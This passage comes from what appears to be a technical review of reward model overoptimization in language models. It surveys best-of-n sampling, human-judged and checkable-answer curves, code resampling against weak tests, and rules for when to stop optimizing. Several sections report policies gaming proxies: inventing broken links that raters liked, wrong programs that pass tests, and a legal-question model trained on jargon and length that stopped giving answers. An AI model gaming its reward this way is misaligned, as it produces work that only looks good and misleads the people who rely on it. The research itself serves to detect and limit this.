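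Huang and colleagues also proved a tighter guarantee for cases where the better policy never makes any response more likely by more than a fixed factor. For answers that are either right or wrong, that factor equals C, and the recommended n is about C · log(1/ε). With C = 20 and ε = 0.01, this gives 92 rather than 440. Both guarantees hold for the same problem but recommend different values of n, so neither predicts where the peak is. They describe how bad the outcome could be under the worst proxy errors of a given average size, and a real proxy may do much better.

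The least favorable errors can occur, since Huang and colleagues constructed problems in which the loss does grow roughly with ε√n. They also proved that on some problems, best-of-n loses at least about ε^(2/3) even with the best choice of n, whereas the best possible method loses only about ε when coverage is good. For ε = 0.001, that is 0.01 instead of 0.001, ignoring constants and logarithms. However, *Revisiting the (Sub)Optimality of Best-of-N for Inference-Time Alignment* (2026) proves that best-of-n is optimal, up to a constant factor, when the goal is to win comparisons rather than to maximize average reward.

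### A method that levels off

In best-of-n sampling, n controls both how many responses the system examines and how strongly it favors the highest scorer. Huang and colleagues propose a method called InferenceTimePessimism that separates the two. It works in three steps:

1. Draw n responses and score them with the proxy.
2. Calculate a cutoff λ, and give each response a weight of (score − λ)/β, or zero if its score is below the cutoff. The cutoff is the value that makes the average weight equal to 1, and β is a setting that the developer chooses.
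3. Go through the responses one at a time, accept each with a probability proportional to its weight, and return the first one accepted.

Suppose scores are spread evenly between 0 and 1 and β is 0.02. The cutoff is then 0.8, and the weights rise from 0 at that score to 10 at a score of 1. No response becomes more than about 10 times as likely as it was under the reference policy, however many responses the system draws. With best-of-n, the highest-scoring response can become almost n times as likely, so a rare flaw at the top of the ranking matters more as n increases.

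With the right β, the method guarantees a loss of at most about ε√C, which is within a constant factor of the best guarantee any method can achieve. This guarantee holds for every sufficiently large n. True reward may still decline somewhat as n increases if it starts above the guaranteed level, but it can't fall below it.

The right β is ε/√C, and a developer usually knows neither ε nor C. With this method, the developer therefore has to choose β instead of n. Choosing β is probably easier, since a larger computing budget no longer makes the answer riskier, but it still requires some information about true reward.

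Huang and colleagues tested both methods on math and science questions, with n = 8,192. On grade-school math problems answered by the small model Phi-3-Mini, best-of-n with the weakest of four reward models reduced accuracy by 5.6% relative to the reference policy. The new method raised it by 0.9%, with a margin of error about as large. With the strongest reward model, best-of-n raised accuracy by 13.1% and the new method by 12.4%, a difference within the margin of error. The comparison favors the new method, because the researchers used the best β for each task but kept n fixed for best-of-n. With a well-chosen n, best-of-n might have done about as well, particularly on questions with a single correct answer, where its guarantee is nearly the best possible.

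## Curves measured against human judges and checkable answers

In most of the evidence so far, true reward has been defined by a larger reward model or a mathematical assumption. Researchers have also measured it by the choices of human judges and by answers that a program can check, which are both closer to what people want. True reward sometimes rises and then falls by these standards too, so the pattern is not just an artifact of using one reward model to grade another. But most of these experiments covered a short range of optimization or had too little data to locate a peak precisely.

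### Human judges

The clearest result with human judges comes from Stiennon and colleagues, who in 2020 trained summarization policies with PPO, using KL penalties of different strengths. Some policies stayed close to the reference policy, and one moved 250 nats away. Labelers compared the policies' summaries with human-written ones. Light optimization improved the summaries, but further optimization made them worse, and eventually higher reward model scores went with lower human preference. OpenAI later placed this kind of decline at around 10 nats.

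The decline is convincing because people judged the summaries, but where it starts is uncertain. Each point on the curve comes from a separate training run, and labels were scarce. Stiennon and colleagues list 981, 215 and 208 comparisons with human-written summaries for policies at 3.8, 9.4 and 19 nats, respectively. If the curve is based on similar numbers of comparisons, a preference rate near 60% has a standard error of about 3 percentage points at both 9.4 and 19 nats. A difference of less than about 9 points between those two policies could be due to chance.

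The reward model behind this curve was trained on about 47,000 comparisons. Its successor was trained on about 65,000, including more than 8,000 between summaries from the policies at 9.4 and 19 nats. The final policies, trained against the newer reward models, were 14 and 18 nats from the reference policy. A 10-nat limit would have excluded both, although labelers preferred the smaller policy's summaries to the human-written ones 61% of the time.

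Stiennon and colleagues also tested best-of-n sampling up to n = 2,048, or 6.6 nats, with several proxies, including ROUGE, which scores a summary by its word overlap with a reference summary. Human preference peaked sooner and much lower with ROUGE than with any of the reward models. ROUGE matched labelers' preferences on about 57% of pairs written by models without human feedback training, but on only about 50%, the chance rate, of pairs from a model with that training. The choice of proxy therefore affects where the peak falls whether humans or a gold model judge the outputs.

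They also found that labelers rated best-of-n and PPO summaries about equally at the same average proxy score, even though the PPO policies had moved further in KL distance. This supports using the proxy score to transfer a limit from one optimizer to another, more strongly than the gold-model curves did. But the researchers mention the comparison only briefly and did not publish its data.

### Checking with a second reward model

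Later experiments with human judges did not push best-of-n sampling far enough to show a decline. In *WebGPT* (Nakano et al., 2021), people preferred the 175-billion-parameter web-browsing model's best-of-64 answers to its single answers 68% of the time. *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Bai, Jones et al., 2022) tested best-of-n with a 52-billion-parameter chatbot, and crowdworkers rated it more helpful at each step from n = 1 to 4, 16 and 64. But n = 64 is only 3.2 nats from the reference policy, so neither experiment rules out a peak at larger n.

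For reinforcement learning, Nakano and colleagues used human evaluations to compare a couple of KL limits for their largest model, and stopped training it at about 12 nats. They also used those evaluations to help choose limits for two smaller models, which they stopped at 6.8 and 10.5 nats. This is an early example of using a threshold measured on one model to guide another. But they put less effort into tuning the smaller models, so it isn't known whether those limits were close to the best ones.

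They described human evaluations as noisy and expensive, and for many experiments they instead used a second reward model, trained on comparisons not used to train the first. Its scores predicted human preference well up to n = 64. They limited this finding to policies that had not been trained with reinforcement learning, and expected the second model's scores to become too high at large enough n.

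Bai and colleagues ran a similar check under reinforcement learning. They split their comparisons in half, trained a reward model on each half, optimized policies against the first model, and scored them with the second. The policies and reward models ranged from 13 million to 52 billion parameters. The two scores agreed closely until about 150,000 training samples, after which the first reward model gave higher scores than the second. Larger reward models were more robust to this optimization.

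The gap between the scores shows that part of the apparent gain was not real. The second score could still be rising, but more slowly, so the gap alone doesn't show that true reward had begun to fall. A developer who stopped as soon as the scores separated might stop well before the peak.

The check can also miss a decline. Bai and colleagues called the check inconclusive because the two reward models might fail in the same way. Crowdworkers from the same pool had labeled both halves of the data, and they often preferred responses containing web links that didn't work. A policy that learned to invent links could therefore raise both scores.

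Crowdworkers also compared snapshots from the researchers' later training runs. The policies improved significantly, but less than the reward model predicted. Much of the shortfall arose because the predictions came from single replies added to conversations that other models had written, whereas the crowdworkers talked with the snapshots from the beginning. A gap between predicted and measured quality can therefore come partly from how the policies were tested, rather than from overoptimization.

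Different aspects of quality may also peak at different times. Earlier in the project, many policies gave the same exaggerated replies to sensitive questions, such as recommending therapy to anyone who expressed displeasure. Bai and colleagues concluded that these policies had been optimized too much for harmlessness and too little for helpfulness. No single stopping point would have suited both goals. Bai and colleagues partly solved the problem by training on a larger share of helpfulness prompts.

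### What noisy labels do to a peak

Random disagreement between judges makes a curve flatter. Suppose each labeler picks the better response with probability q and labelers make mistakes independently. Two labelers then agree with probability

q² + (1 − q)².

The 73% agreement among Stiennon and colleagues' researchers corresponds to a q of 0.84. At that q, if a policy's response is really better in 70% of comparisons, labelers will prefer it only about 64% of the time. Labeler error moves every preference rate about a third of the way toward 50%. The peak stays in the same place, but detecting a given drop takes roughly twice as many labels.

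Detecting a shallow peak takes many labels. If the measured preference rate fell from 61% to 59%, a developer would need about 9,400 labels for each of the two policies to have an 80% chance of detecting the drop.

Noise may be worst near the peak. Bai and colleagues found that a reward model predicted 74% of human choices between responses from early models, 70% between responses from best-of-n sampling, and 67% between responses from policies trained with reinforcement learning. Better responses are probably harder to tell apart, for people as well as for reward models.

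Systematic errors are more serious because they can move the peak. Stiennon and colleagues found that longer summaries accounted for about 5 percentage points of people's preference for their policies. If judges give too much credit for length, measured preference could keep rising after the summaries start getting worse, and more labels from the same judges would not correct this.

### Ranking answers to math problems

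Problems with known answers avoid disagreement between judges. Cobbe, Kosaraju and colleagues (2021), in *Training Verifiers to Solve Math Word Problems*, introduced GSM8K, a collection of 8,500 grade-school math problems, of which about 1,000 are for testing. They trained a verifier, a model that estimates the probability that a solution is correct, in three steps:

1. Train a language model briefly on the 7,500 training problems.
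2. Have it write 100 solutions to each problem, and label each solution by whether its final answer is correct.
3. Train the verifier to predict these labels.

At test time, the language model generated many solutions to each problem and the verifier chose one. This is best-of-n sampling, with the verifier's estimate as the proxy reward and the correctness of the final answer as the true reward. With 6-billion-parameter models, accuracy improved up to n = 400, or 5 nats, and then started to fall. Cobbe and colleagues suggested that a larger search was more likely to find incorrect solutions that the verifier rated highly. They used n = 100 for most experiments because it captured most of the benefit with much less computation.

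This is an early example of a peak measured with checkable answers, but its location is imprecise. Accuracy near 50% on 1,000 problems has a standard error of 1.6 percentage points. Testing every n on the same problems makes differences between values of n clearer, but neighboring values may still be indistinguishable.

*V-STaR* (2024) shows how much the useful range of n depends on the verifier. One verifier was trained to label solutions as right or wrong, much as in the work of Cobbe and colleagues. Another was trained on the same data with DPO, which learns directly from preferences. On GSM8K, the first verifier was no longer effective for search above 4 candidates. The second remained far better than a majority vote up to 64 candidates, after which its lead shrank slightly. Cobbe and colleagues used the same task in 2021, but a limit of 400 candidates taken from their experiment would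 have been about 100 times too high for the first verifier.

Even an exact answer check covers only part of what people want. Wang and colleagues point out that checkable rewards typically ignore the reasoning behind an answer. Cobbe and colleagues acknowledged that some solutions reach the right answer through flawed reasoning, and they labeled those solutions correct. A curve measured this way locates the peak for correct answers, which may not be the peak for sound reasoning. Tasks such as giving advice often have no answer to check.

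### Resampling until code passes its tests

Programmers can test code automatically, so a simple way to use a language model is to keep sampling programs until one passes. *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling* (Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan, 2024) studied what happens when the tests miss some errors. It used HumanEval and MBPP, two sets of short Python tasks for which other researchers had written much more thorough tests. The original tests served as the proxy, and the thorough ones approximated true correctness. The study collected at least 200 programs per task on HumanEval and 50 on MBPP.

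Resampling makes it more likely that some program passes the original tests, but not that a passing program is correct, so accuracy levels off. Passing programs from weaker models were wrong more often, so these models' accuracy leveled off at a lower point. For several models, even unlimited resampling could not match the accuracy of a single attempt by GPT-4o.

Resampling programs until one passes a test differs from best-of-n sampling with a reward model because a test has only two outcomes. The search stops once a program passes, since no higher score is possible. If 5% of a model's programs pass, resampling can move its output distribution at most 3 nats from the reference policy, however many samples are drawn.

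A peak appears only when a wrong program is worse than no program. Stroebl and colleagues gave a correct program a value of 1, no program a value of 0, and a wrong program that passed the tests a penalty between 0 and 8. With realistic penalties, the best limit on attempts was often below 10. When the penalty exceeded 1, the best limit was sometimes zero, meaning it was better not to use the model.

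The peak comes from mixing easy and hard tasks. On any one task, the chance that a passing program is correct stays the same however many attempts the model makes, so more attempts either always help or always hurt. Suppose half the tasks are easy, and on these half of the model's programs are correct and the rest fail the tests. On the hard tasks, 1% of programs are correct, 4% are wrong but pass, and the rest fail. If a correct program scores 1, a wrong one that passes scores −1, and a failure scores 0, the average score is 0.24 with one attempt, 0.42 with up to five, and 0.22 with up to 50. The first few attempts solve most of the easy tasks, and later ones mostly add wrong programs on the hard tasks. If wrong programs that pass score 0 instead, the average rises toward 0.60 and never falls.

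With the same model and the same tests, true reward can therefore peak in one application and not in another. A wrong program might be a minor nuisance to a programmer who reviews every line, but in security software it could be much worse than no program. A limit on attempts chosen for one of these applications should not be reused for the other, even if every measured error rate is the same.

Stroebl and colleagues also found that wrong programs that passed the tests were less readable and followed naming and formatting instructions less well than correct ones. They assumed that any program passing the thorough tests was correct, so if some were wrong, the true ceilings are even lower.

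### Measurements on newer models

The models in these experiments are old, and *Sample, Mix, or Verify?* (2026) reports that wrong outputs from stronger models pass fixed checks more often. This is compatible with the finding that weaker models have lower ceilings. Suppose a weak model is right 30% of the time and 10% of its wrong answers pass, while a strong model is right 90% of the time and 40% of its wrong answers pass. If correct answers always pass, about 19% of the weak model's passing answers are wrong, compared with 4% for the strong model. The strong model is still safer to use, but the check's 10% error rate on the weak model's wrong answers would greatly understate its 40% error rate on the strong model's. The paper recommends measuring a check's error rate again whenever the model changes.

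The paper also finds that adding AI judges can make a panel more likely to accept a wrong answer when the judges share blind spots. For example, if each judge has a 60% chance of accepting a particular wrong answer, a majority of nine judges will accept it about 73% of the time.

In a recent reinforcement learning experiment, true reward fell with no visible rise. In *Better Call Reward*, Sahoo and Shenk (2026) trained Qwen3-8B on yes-or-no legal questions with a proxy that rewarded citations, legal jargon and length, but not correct answers. They used group relative policy optimization (GRPO), an algorithm that scores each response against others to the same prompt. The run lasted 476 steps, and they measured accuracy on 84 questions at three early checkpoints.

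| Step | Logged KL (nats) | Proxy reward | Accuracy | Correct answers out of 84 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 15 | 0.0009 | −0.350 | 0.500 | 42 |
| 30 | 0.0020 | −0.342 | 0.440 | 37 |
| 45 | 0.0073 | −0.088 | 0.333 | 28 |

The first drop is only five questions and could easily be chance. The whole drop, from 42 correct answers to 28, is about twice its standard error, assuming the two measurements are independent. Accuracy may have risen slightly before step 15, but nothing in the proxy suggests that it would. The results fit an immediate decline, although three checkpoints from one run can't establish the shape of the curve.

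The KL values are far below the roughly 10 nats at which true reward began to fall for summarization policies. They may be averages per token, which is how GRPO software often reports KL distance. If so, the distance for a whole response at step 45 would be closer to 1 nat, since responses were well over 100 tokens long. Either way, a KL limit based on the summarization results would not have prevented the decline.

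By the end of training, accuracy on a larger set of 320 questions had fallen from 50% to 7%, mainly because the share of responses with an answer in the required form had fallen from 90% to 11%. The proxy rewarded length, and responses grew to the limit of 256 tokens. Since the answer was supposed to come last, the limit could have cut it off. Sahoo and Shenk could not tell how much of the drop in usable answers came from this and how much came from the policy learning to avoid answering.

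The size of the decline depends on how the score treats a missing answer. Accuracy counts it as wrong, but Sahoo and Shenk also tracked a score that gives 1 point for a correct answer, −1 for a wrong one and 0 for none. On the 320 questions, that score fell only from 0.10 to about 0.03, because the policy gave far fewer wrong answers as well as fewer correct ones.

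## Rules that choose a stopping point from limited knowledge of the truth

The experiments described above measured true reward along the whole curve, including the part a developer would want to avoid. A developer who could make that many measurements would have little need for a stopping rule. Researchers have proposed several rules that require less information, ranging from true scores for a sample of responses to a single number for how wrong the proxy might be.

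### Solving for the best n

HedgeTune, which Khalaf and colleagues developed for best-of-n sampling, needs a set of responses with both proxy scores and true scores. Extrapolating a fitted curve requires an assumption about the curve's equation, but HedgeTune estimates the slope directly from the scores. It has three steps:

1. Rank the responses by proxy score and convert each score to a percentile u, between 0 and 1.
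2. Use the true scores to estimate Q(u), the average true reward at each percentile.
3. Find the n at which a small increase in n no longer changes the average true reward.

The true scores can come from people, or from an AI judge that is too expensive to use on every response.

Best-of-n gives responses at percentile u a weight of n·uⁿ⁻¹, so the average true reward is the integral of Q(u)·n·uⁿ⁻¹. Setting its slope with respect to n to zero gives

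∫₀¹ Q(u)(1 + n log u)uⁿ⁻¹ du = 0.

The factor 1 + n log u is positive for percentiales above e^(−1/n) and negative below. With n = 100, the sign changes at the 99th percentile, so increasing n makes the top 1% of responses more likely and the rest less likely. At the solution, the true reward gained from the top 1% equals the true reward lost from the rest.

Khalaf and colleagues illustrate this with an invented proxy for which Q(u) is proportional to u¹²(1 − u), so true reward is highest at the 92nd percentile and falls to zero at the very top. The condition gives n = 12.5. If Q is scaled so that its highest value is 1, the average true reward is 0.68 at both n = 12 and n = 13, compared with 0.19 at n = 1 and 0.27 at n = 100.

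The researchers also tested HedgeTune on 60,000 summaries of a single Reddit post. The true reward was a reward model's score, and the proxy matched it except near the top, where they reversed the order so that better summaries got lower proxy scores. True reward rose and then fell, and HedgeTune located the peaks.

Khalaf and colleagues ran a more realistic test with 800 prompts and 12,600 responses to each from a Pythia model with 1.4 billion parameters. A reward model trained on human preferences provided the gold scores. They trained small proxies on 10,000 to 80,000 comparisons, with and without random errors in a quarter of the labels, using four random seeds for each combination. When gold reward rose and then fell, they could find the n at the peak. But with some proxies gold reward fell from the start, so the best n was 1, and with others it fell or stayed flat at first and then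 rose at large n. So a limit on n that suited one proxy could be quite wrong for another, even with the same policy and prompts.

The late rises also show that solving the equation can return the worst n instead of the best, because average true reward is flat at a trough as well as at a peak. This can happen even for a curve that fits the single-extremum theorem. A developer can avoid the problem by using the same scores to calculate average true reward at every n and choosing the n with the highest average. This takes no extra labels, so the equation is probably more useful for explaining why a peak occurs than for finding it.

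### Labels for rare responses

Collecting the true scores takes the most effort. In the test with 800 prompts, the gold model had scored about 10 million responses, far more than people could judge. The test therefore provides little evidence about how well the method would work with a few hundred human labels.

If true reward peaks at a large n, most labels in a random sample go to responses that best-of-n would rarely select. With n = 1,000, the selected response is in the top 0.5% by proxy reward more than 99% of the time, but a random sample of 2,000 responses contains only about ten from that group. In general, M labels on random responses estimate the average true reward of best-of-n about as precisely as 2M/n labels on selected responses would, so the 2,000 labels in this example are equivalent to about four.

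A developer can use far fewer labels by letting the proxy determine which responses to label. Suppose the developer runs best-of-1,000 on 400 prompts and asks people to judge only the winners. If about half the winners are good, the estimate of that share has a standard error of 2.5 percentage points. A random sample would need about 200,000 labels to match that precision. The developer must generate 400,000 responses, but computation is usually much cheaper than expert judgment.

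With the same scores, a developer can instead keep n fixed and weaken the preference for high proxy scores. Soft best-of-n draws n responses and picks one with probability proportional to e^(λr), where r is the proxy score. The choice is random when λ is zero, and the method is ordinary best-of-n when λ is very large. In the test on Reddit summaries, reversing the proxy's order for only the top 5% was enough for a well-chosen λ to improve true reward by 10% over best-of-n, starting at n of about 50. Wang and colleagues recommend this general approach of controlling how heavily the proxy influences the choice instead of searching harder. Choosing λ is harder than choosing n, though. Khalaf and colleagues found that simple estimates were numerically unstable, and their theorem does not cover soft best-of-n.

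### Training up to a proxy score

In reinforcement learning, an obvious limit is the average proxy score at which true reward starts to fall. Moskovitz, Singh and colleagues call this score a proxy point in *Confronting Reward Model Overoptimization with Constrained RLHF* (2023). They used two proxy rewards to train GPT-2, an early language model, to continue everyday conversations. One measured how closely a reply's wording matched a reference reply, and the other measured whether the two replies had the same purpose, such as asking a question. The true reward was an average of several other automatic measures of word quality and variety.

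The researchers first trained policies on each of the two proxies separately, with five random seeds for each. For both proxies, the true reward rose and then fell, which gave each one a proxy point. But these points were not the best limits for training on both proxies together, because the two scores were correlated.

An invented example shows why correlation between proxy scores matters. Suppose true reward is highest when two proxy scores, x and y, both equal 1, and falls with the squared distance from that point. Training on x alone also raises y, but only half as fast. When x reaches 1, y is only 0.5, so more training helps by raising y, and true reward peaks at x = 1.2. If training on y raised x in the same way, a separate run on y would also give a limit of 1.2. Using both limits together would overshoot the best value of 1 on both scores.

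Moskovitz and colleagues dealt with this by fitting a surface to the measurements from all ten runs. The surface predicts true reward from the two proxy scores, and they used its highest point as a joint limit. This led to better performance than separate limits on the two scores.

Once they had the limits, they trained a policy to reach both while staying as close as possible to the reference policy. Throughout training, the algorithm raises the weight on a proxy if its score is below the limit. If the score overshoots, the weight can become negative and push the score back down. Another version treated the limits as minimums and did slightly worse, perhaps because one score kept rising past its proxy point.

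The limits needed to be fairly accurate. Setting them 10% lower made the policy improve faster at first but level off at a lower true reward, while setting them 10% higher led to overoptimization. With good limits, the training length mattered less. When training ran for three times as long as planned, the constrained policy was more stable than one trained with ordinary PPO.

This approach takes a lot of computation because a developer has to run past the peak several times to find the limits. To reduce this, Moskovitz and colleagues also searched for the limits within a single run. They trained the policy to a candidate pair of scores, measured true reward, and used a standard search algorithm to choose the next pair. The search took 256,000 training steps, compared with 1.28 million for ten runs of the usual length, and performed well. However, the researchers point out that the range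 of workable limits was small, so the first guesses had a fair chance of being good. The search also requires measuring true reward on demand, which would be much slower with human judges than with automatic measures.

A later experiment in *Mitigating Reward Over-Optimization in RLHF via Behavior-Supported Regularization* casts doubt on whether a proxy score is enough to locate the peak. It included this kind of constrained training as a baseline, with a gold reward model of 8 billion parameters. The constraint kept the proxy score near its limit, but the gold reward continued to change. Very different policies can have the same average proxy score, so the policy can keep changing while the score stays steady. A developer might do better to stop training when the score reaches the limit, although that gives up the chance to move the policy back toward the reference policy.

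The same study suggests a warning sign that needs no true scores. The researchers identified tokens (words or parts of words) in the policy's responses that had essentially no support in the proxy's training data. The proxy agreed with the gold model on 75.9% of comparisons involving responses without such tokens, but on only 58.1% of those involving responses with them. In ordinary training, the number of unsupported tokens rose sharply as overoptimization set in. The researchers used this information to steer training, not to decide when to stop, so nobody yet knows what count should trigger a stop.

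### A rule with a guarantee

*Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning* (Karwowski, Bai and colleagues, 2023) presents a rule that provably stops training before true reward falls. The rule requires no true scores during training, but the developer must know how much the true reward could differ from the proxy.

The rule describes policies geometrically. In a small decision problem, a list of how often a policy takes each action in each situation, counting later actions less, describes that policy. Each list is a point in space, and the points for all possible policies fill a region with flat sides. A reward function corresponds to the direction in which the reward rises fastest. The angle between the proxy's direction and the true reward's direction measures how much the two disagree. At an angle of zero, they rank all policies the same way.

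Training begins inside the region and moves the policy roughly in the proxy's direction. If the angle between the proxy's direction and the true reward's direction is less than 90 degrees, true reward rises too. Eventually the policy reaches a side of the region and can improve the proxy only by sliding along that side. The new direction may be further from the true reward's direction, so true reward can start to fall while proxy reward is still rising.

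Suppose the proxy's direction is north and the true reward's direction is at most 40 degrees away from it. If the policy has to slide along a side that runs 30 degrees east of north, each unit of movement raises the proxy by cos 30°, or 87%, as much as a unit of movement due north. In the worst case, the true reward's direction is 40 degrees west of north, which is 70 degrees from the path. True reward still rises, because cos 70° is positive. If the side runs 60 degrees east of north, the proxy gain is 50% of the maximum, and true reward could fall because its direction could be 100 degrees from the path.

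The dividing line is a path 50 degrees from north, where the proxy gain is 64% of the maximum. In general, if the assumed angle is θ, true reward is safe as long as the proxy gain per unit of movement is at least sin θ times the maximum. The rule is therefore to stop at the first step where

(proxy gain) / (change in behavior) < sin θ · (maximum proxy gain per unit of change),

where the change in behavior is the straight-line distance between the two lists of action frequencies. Karwowski and colleagues proved that if the gain per unit of change falls steadily during training, this stopping point has the best worst-case true reward of any point on the training path. The pseudocode in the paper appears to have the inequality the wrong way round. It continues only while the gain is below the limit, so it would normally stop before the first step, when the gain is highest.

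To see how common a decline is, the researchers generated 30,400 test cases with random rewards in small environments, such as grids of up to 14 by 14 squares. They created proxies at a range of angles to each true reward by mixing it with another random reward. True reward rose and then fell in 19.3% of cases. This figure depends on how they generated the rewards, so it isn't an estimate of how often overoptimization happens in language models.

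The rule prevented every one of these declines, but it gave up between 10% and 44% of the reward on average, depending on the type and size of the environment. The loss is large because the rule guards against the worst case. In the example where the path runs 60 degrees east of north, the rule stops because true reward might fall by 0.17 per unit of movement. But if the true reward's direction is 40 degrees east of north, stopping gives up a gain of 0.94 per unit. In the roughly 80% of cases without a decline, stopping early could only reduce true reward. The rule is most useful when a decline would be unacceptable or when the proxy is fairly accurate, since the loss was smaller when the angle was small.

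The guarantee also depends on the assumed angle. If a developer assumes 20 degrees and the real angle is 40, the policy can be as badly overoptimized as with no rule. Assuming too large an angle is safe but stops optimization even earlier. Karwowski and colleagues suggest estimating the angle from expert judgments or from the amount of data behind the proxy, so the rule still requires some knowledge of the true reward.

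Applying the rule directly to a language model would be impractical. Every partial response counts as a separate situation, and a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens allows about 10⁴⁷ sequences of ten tokens. Action frequencies could be estimated from samples, but Karwowski and colleagues warn that this may take a lot of computation and be noisy. Using d, the square root of the KL distance, instead would lose the guarantee and might not work well even as a rough guide. In the best-of-n experiments of Gao and colleagues, proxy reward rose almost in a straight line with d, so its slope was of little use for predicting a peak in true reward.

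Karwowski and colleagues also suggest collecting more information about the true reward when training reaches the stopping point. The developer could then update the proxy and continue training instead of accepting the loss.

### Checking agreement before training

It would take even less work to test a proxy before any optimization and predict how long it will stay useful. In *Efficiently Aligning Language Models with Online Natural Language Feedback*, Ye and Benton (2026) examined whether a proxy's agreement with an expert predicts this. They trained Qwen3-8B to write short stories and Claude Haiku 4.5 to plan alignment research experiments. In each case, the proxy was based on the same model as the policy, and a stronger Claude model stood in for the human expert.

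Their measure of agreement compares responses to the same prompt. For each response, they calculate how far the proxy's score is above or below its average for that prompt, and do the same for the expert's score. They then calculate the correlation between the two sets of differences and average it over prompts. Comparing within prompts keeps a proxy from looking accurate just because it gives higher scores to topics that tend to produce good stories.

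There is good reason to expect this number to matter. Suppose a small training step changes each response's probability in proportion to its proxy score minus the prompt's average. The average expert score then changes in proportion to the average product of the two scores' differences from their prompt averages, which is positive whenever the scores are positively correlated. But this calculation only estimates the slope at the start of the curve, which is little help in locating the peak.

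Among proxies with similar designs, such as those that followed different written grading rubrics, the ones that agreed more with the expert before training usually led to better policies. Agreement was a less reliable guide when comparing proxies with different designs. Some proxies that learned from a few graded examples in their prompt had high agreement, but policies overoptimized against them sooner than against the rubric-based ones.

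The clearest evidence against relying on an early check comes from proxies updated over several rounds of expert feedback. Near the original policy, proxies from different rounds agreed with the expert about equally well, but after several hundred training steps, the later proxies agreed with the expert more than the earlier ones did. A check before training would have missed this difference. When Ye and Benton restarted training from the original policy, the policies trained with the second- and third-round proxies matched one trained directly on expert scores, but the policy trained with the first-round proxy did not. A better test might measure agreement on responses from a policy that has already gone through similar training, since the proxy will have to score responses like these.

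Ye and Benton found that repeating the calculation during training did not solve the problem. It overwhelmingly predicted gains in expert score, even while the score was falling. At one step it correctly predicted a decline but greatly underestimated its size. They suggest that some failures, such as incoherent or overlong responses, cause sudden drops that a calculation based on small changes misses.

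The check also requires a lot of expert scoring, since measuring the correlation clearly took about 1,000 scored responses. Even a much better check might not provide a usable step limit, because Ye and Benton found that runs with identical data but different random seeds could start to overoptimize at quite different points. They ran only one or two seeds for each method, so the size of this variation is uncertain, but it is a serious obstacle to reusing a step count from an earlier run.

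### Checking during training

Because the early checks were unreliable, Ye and Benton also measured expert scores during training. For their proxies based on rubrics and graded examples, they collected 100 expert scores every 50 steps. They stopped and updated the proxy if the average had fallen by at least one standard deviation since the last check, and otherwise continued. If the standard deviation refers to the uncertainty in the difference between two checks, a policy whose quality had not changed would trigger a stop about 16% of the time. Requiring a larger drop would cause fewer false alarms but allow more overoptimization before stopping.

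With rubrics, the story-writing run used about 3,000 expert scores and recovered up to 35% of the improvement possible from training directly on expert scores, which used about 50 times as many. Most of the 3,000 scores went toward choosing between proxies and watching for a decline, so even a simple stopping rule can use up much of a labeling budget. The researchers considered this worthwhile because an overoptimized policy was difficult to repair. A developer who saves a copy of the policy at each check can return to the best one, so overshooting wastes computation but does no lasting damage.

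*EvalStop* (2026) automates this kind of check for companies that train many models on shared computers. It monitors scores on separate evaluations and stops a run when they suggest overoptimization. In simulations that mixed healthy and overoptimized runs, 98% of the runs it stopped were overoptimized, and it stopped 1.5% of the healthy ones. A rule that stopped runs when the training loss leveled off caught about half as many overoptimized runs. Stopping every run at a fixed point in training cut off far too many healthy ones. These results support monitoring an independent evaluation instead of the training loss, but simulated scores may be easier to interpret than real ones.

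### Limiting the worst case without finding a peak

A quantilizer limits how much optimization can increase the chance of a bad outcome, wherever true reward peaks. *New paper* (2015), an announcement from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, introduced the idea, which came from institute researcher Jessica Taylor. The motivating example is a system that tries to make money on the stock market without regard for whether it causes a crash.

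A quantilizer ranks the options by proxy score and picks at random from the top fraction q, instead of taking the single best. With a language model, a developer could draw 1,000 responses from the reference policy and choose at random among the ten with the highest proxy scores, for a q of 1%. This can't make any response more than 100 times as likely as it was under the reference policy. If one in a million of the reference policy's responses is disastrous, at most one in 10,000 of the quantilizer's responses will be, even if the proxy ranks every disastrous response at the top.

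Best-of-n has a similar limit, since it makes no response more than n times as likely, but a quantilizer's limit is lower for the same average rank. The winner of best-of-99 is at the 99th percentile on average, and some responses can become almost 99 times as likely. A quantilizer with a q of 2% also averages the 99th percentile, but it makes no response more than 50 times as likely, so its worst case is about half as bad.

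The guarantee requires no knowledge of the peak, but the best q still depends on the true reward. With the earlier proxy, for which average true reward at percentile u is u − 0.25u⁹⁹, a quantilizer's average true reward is 0.93 when q is 7% but only 0.84 when q is 1%. As q decreases, average true reward rises and then falls, just as it does when n increases in best-of-n. The quantilizer's peak is slightly higher than best-of-n's maximum of 0.91 for this proxy.

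A developer who cares mainly about disasters can choose q from the reference policy's disaster rate and the highest acceptable rate. The reference policy's rate can be hard to estimate. To be 95% confident that it is below one in a million, a developer would need to check about 3 million responses and find no disasters. The method also offers little protection if the reference policy is already dangerous.

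A quantilizer's limit is easy to apply when choosing among sampled responses, but harder to build into a model through training. In a comment on its newsletter, the research organization Forethought calls training a quantilizer an open problem. Ordinary reinforcement learning does not limit how much more likely a particular response can become, and a KL penalty controls only an average over responses.

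### Comparison of the rules

| Rule | Required knowledge of the truth | What it limits | Evidence | Main cost or weakness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HedgeTune | True scores for many responses, especially those with the highest proxy scores | n, or λ in soft best-of-n | Khalaf and colleagues: 800 prompts with 12,600 responses each | Can return a trough instead of a peak |
| Proxy points | Repeated measurements of true reward during training | Average proxy score | Moskovitz and colleagues: GPT-2 with two proxies | About ten runs, or a long search; true reward can change while the proxy score stays fixed |
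| Angle rule | An upper limit on the angle between proxy and true reward | Proxy gain per unit of behavioral change | Karwowski and colleagues: no declines in 30,400 small test cases | Lost 10% to 44% of reward on average; impractical for language models |
| Agreement check before training | About 1,000 expert scores | Nothing directly; helps choose between similar proxies | Ye and Benton: stories and research plans | Does not predict when true reward will peak |
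| Regular checks during training | About 100 expert scores every 50 steps, or a separate evaluation | Number of training steps | Ye and Benton; *EvalStop* in simulation | Detects a decline only after it starts |
| Quantilizer | The reference policy's rate of disasters and an acceptable rate | How much more likely any response can become | Mathematical guarantee | The best q still depends on true reward; no established training method |

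## Forecasting when reward hacking takes over in reinforcement learning on code

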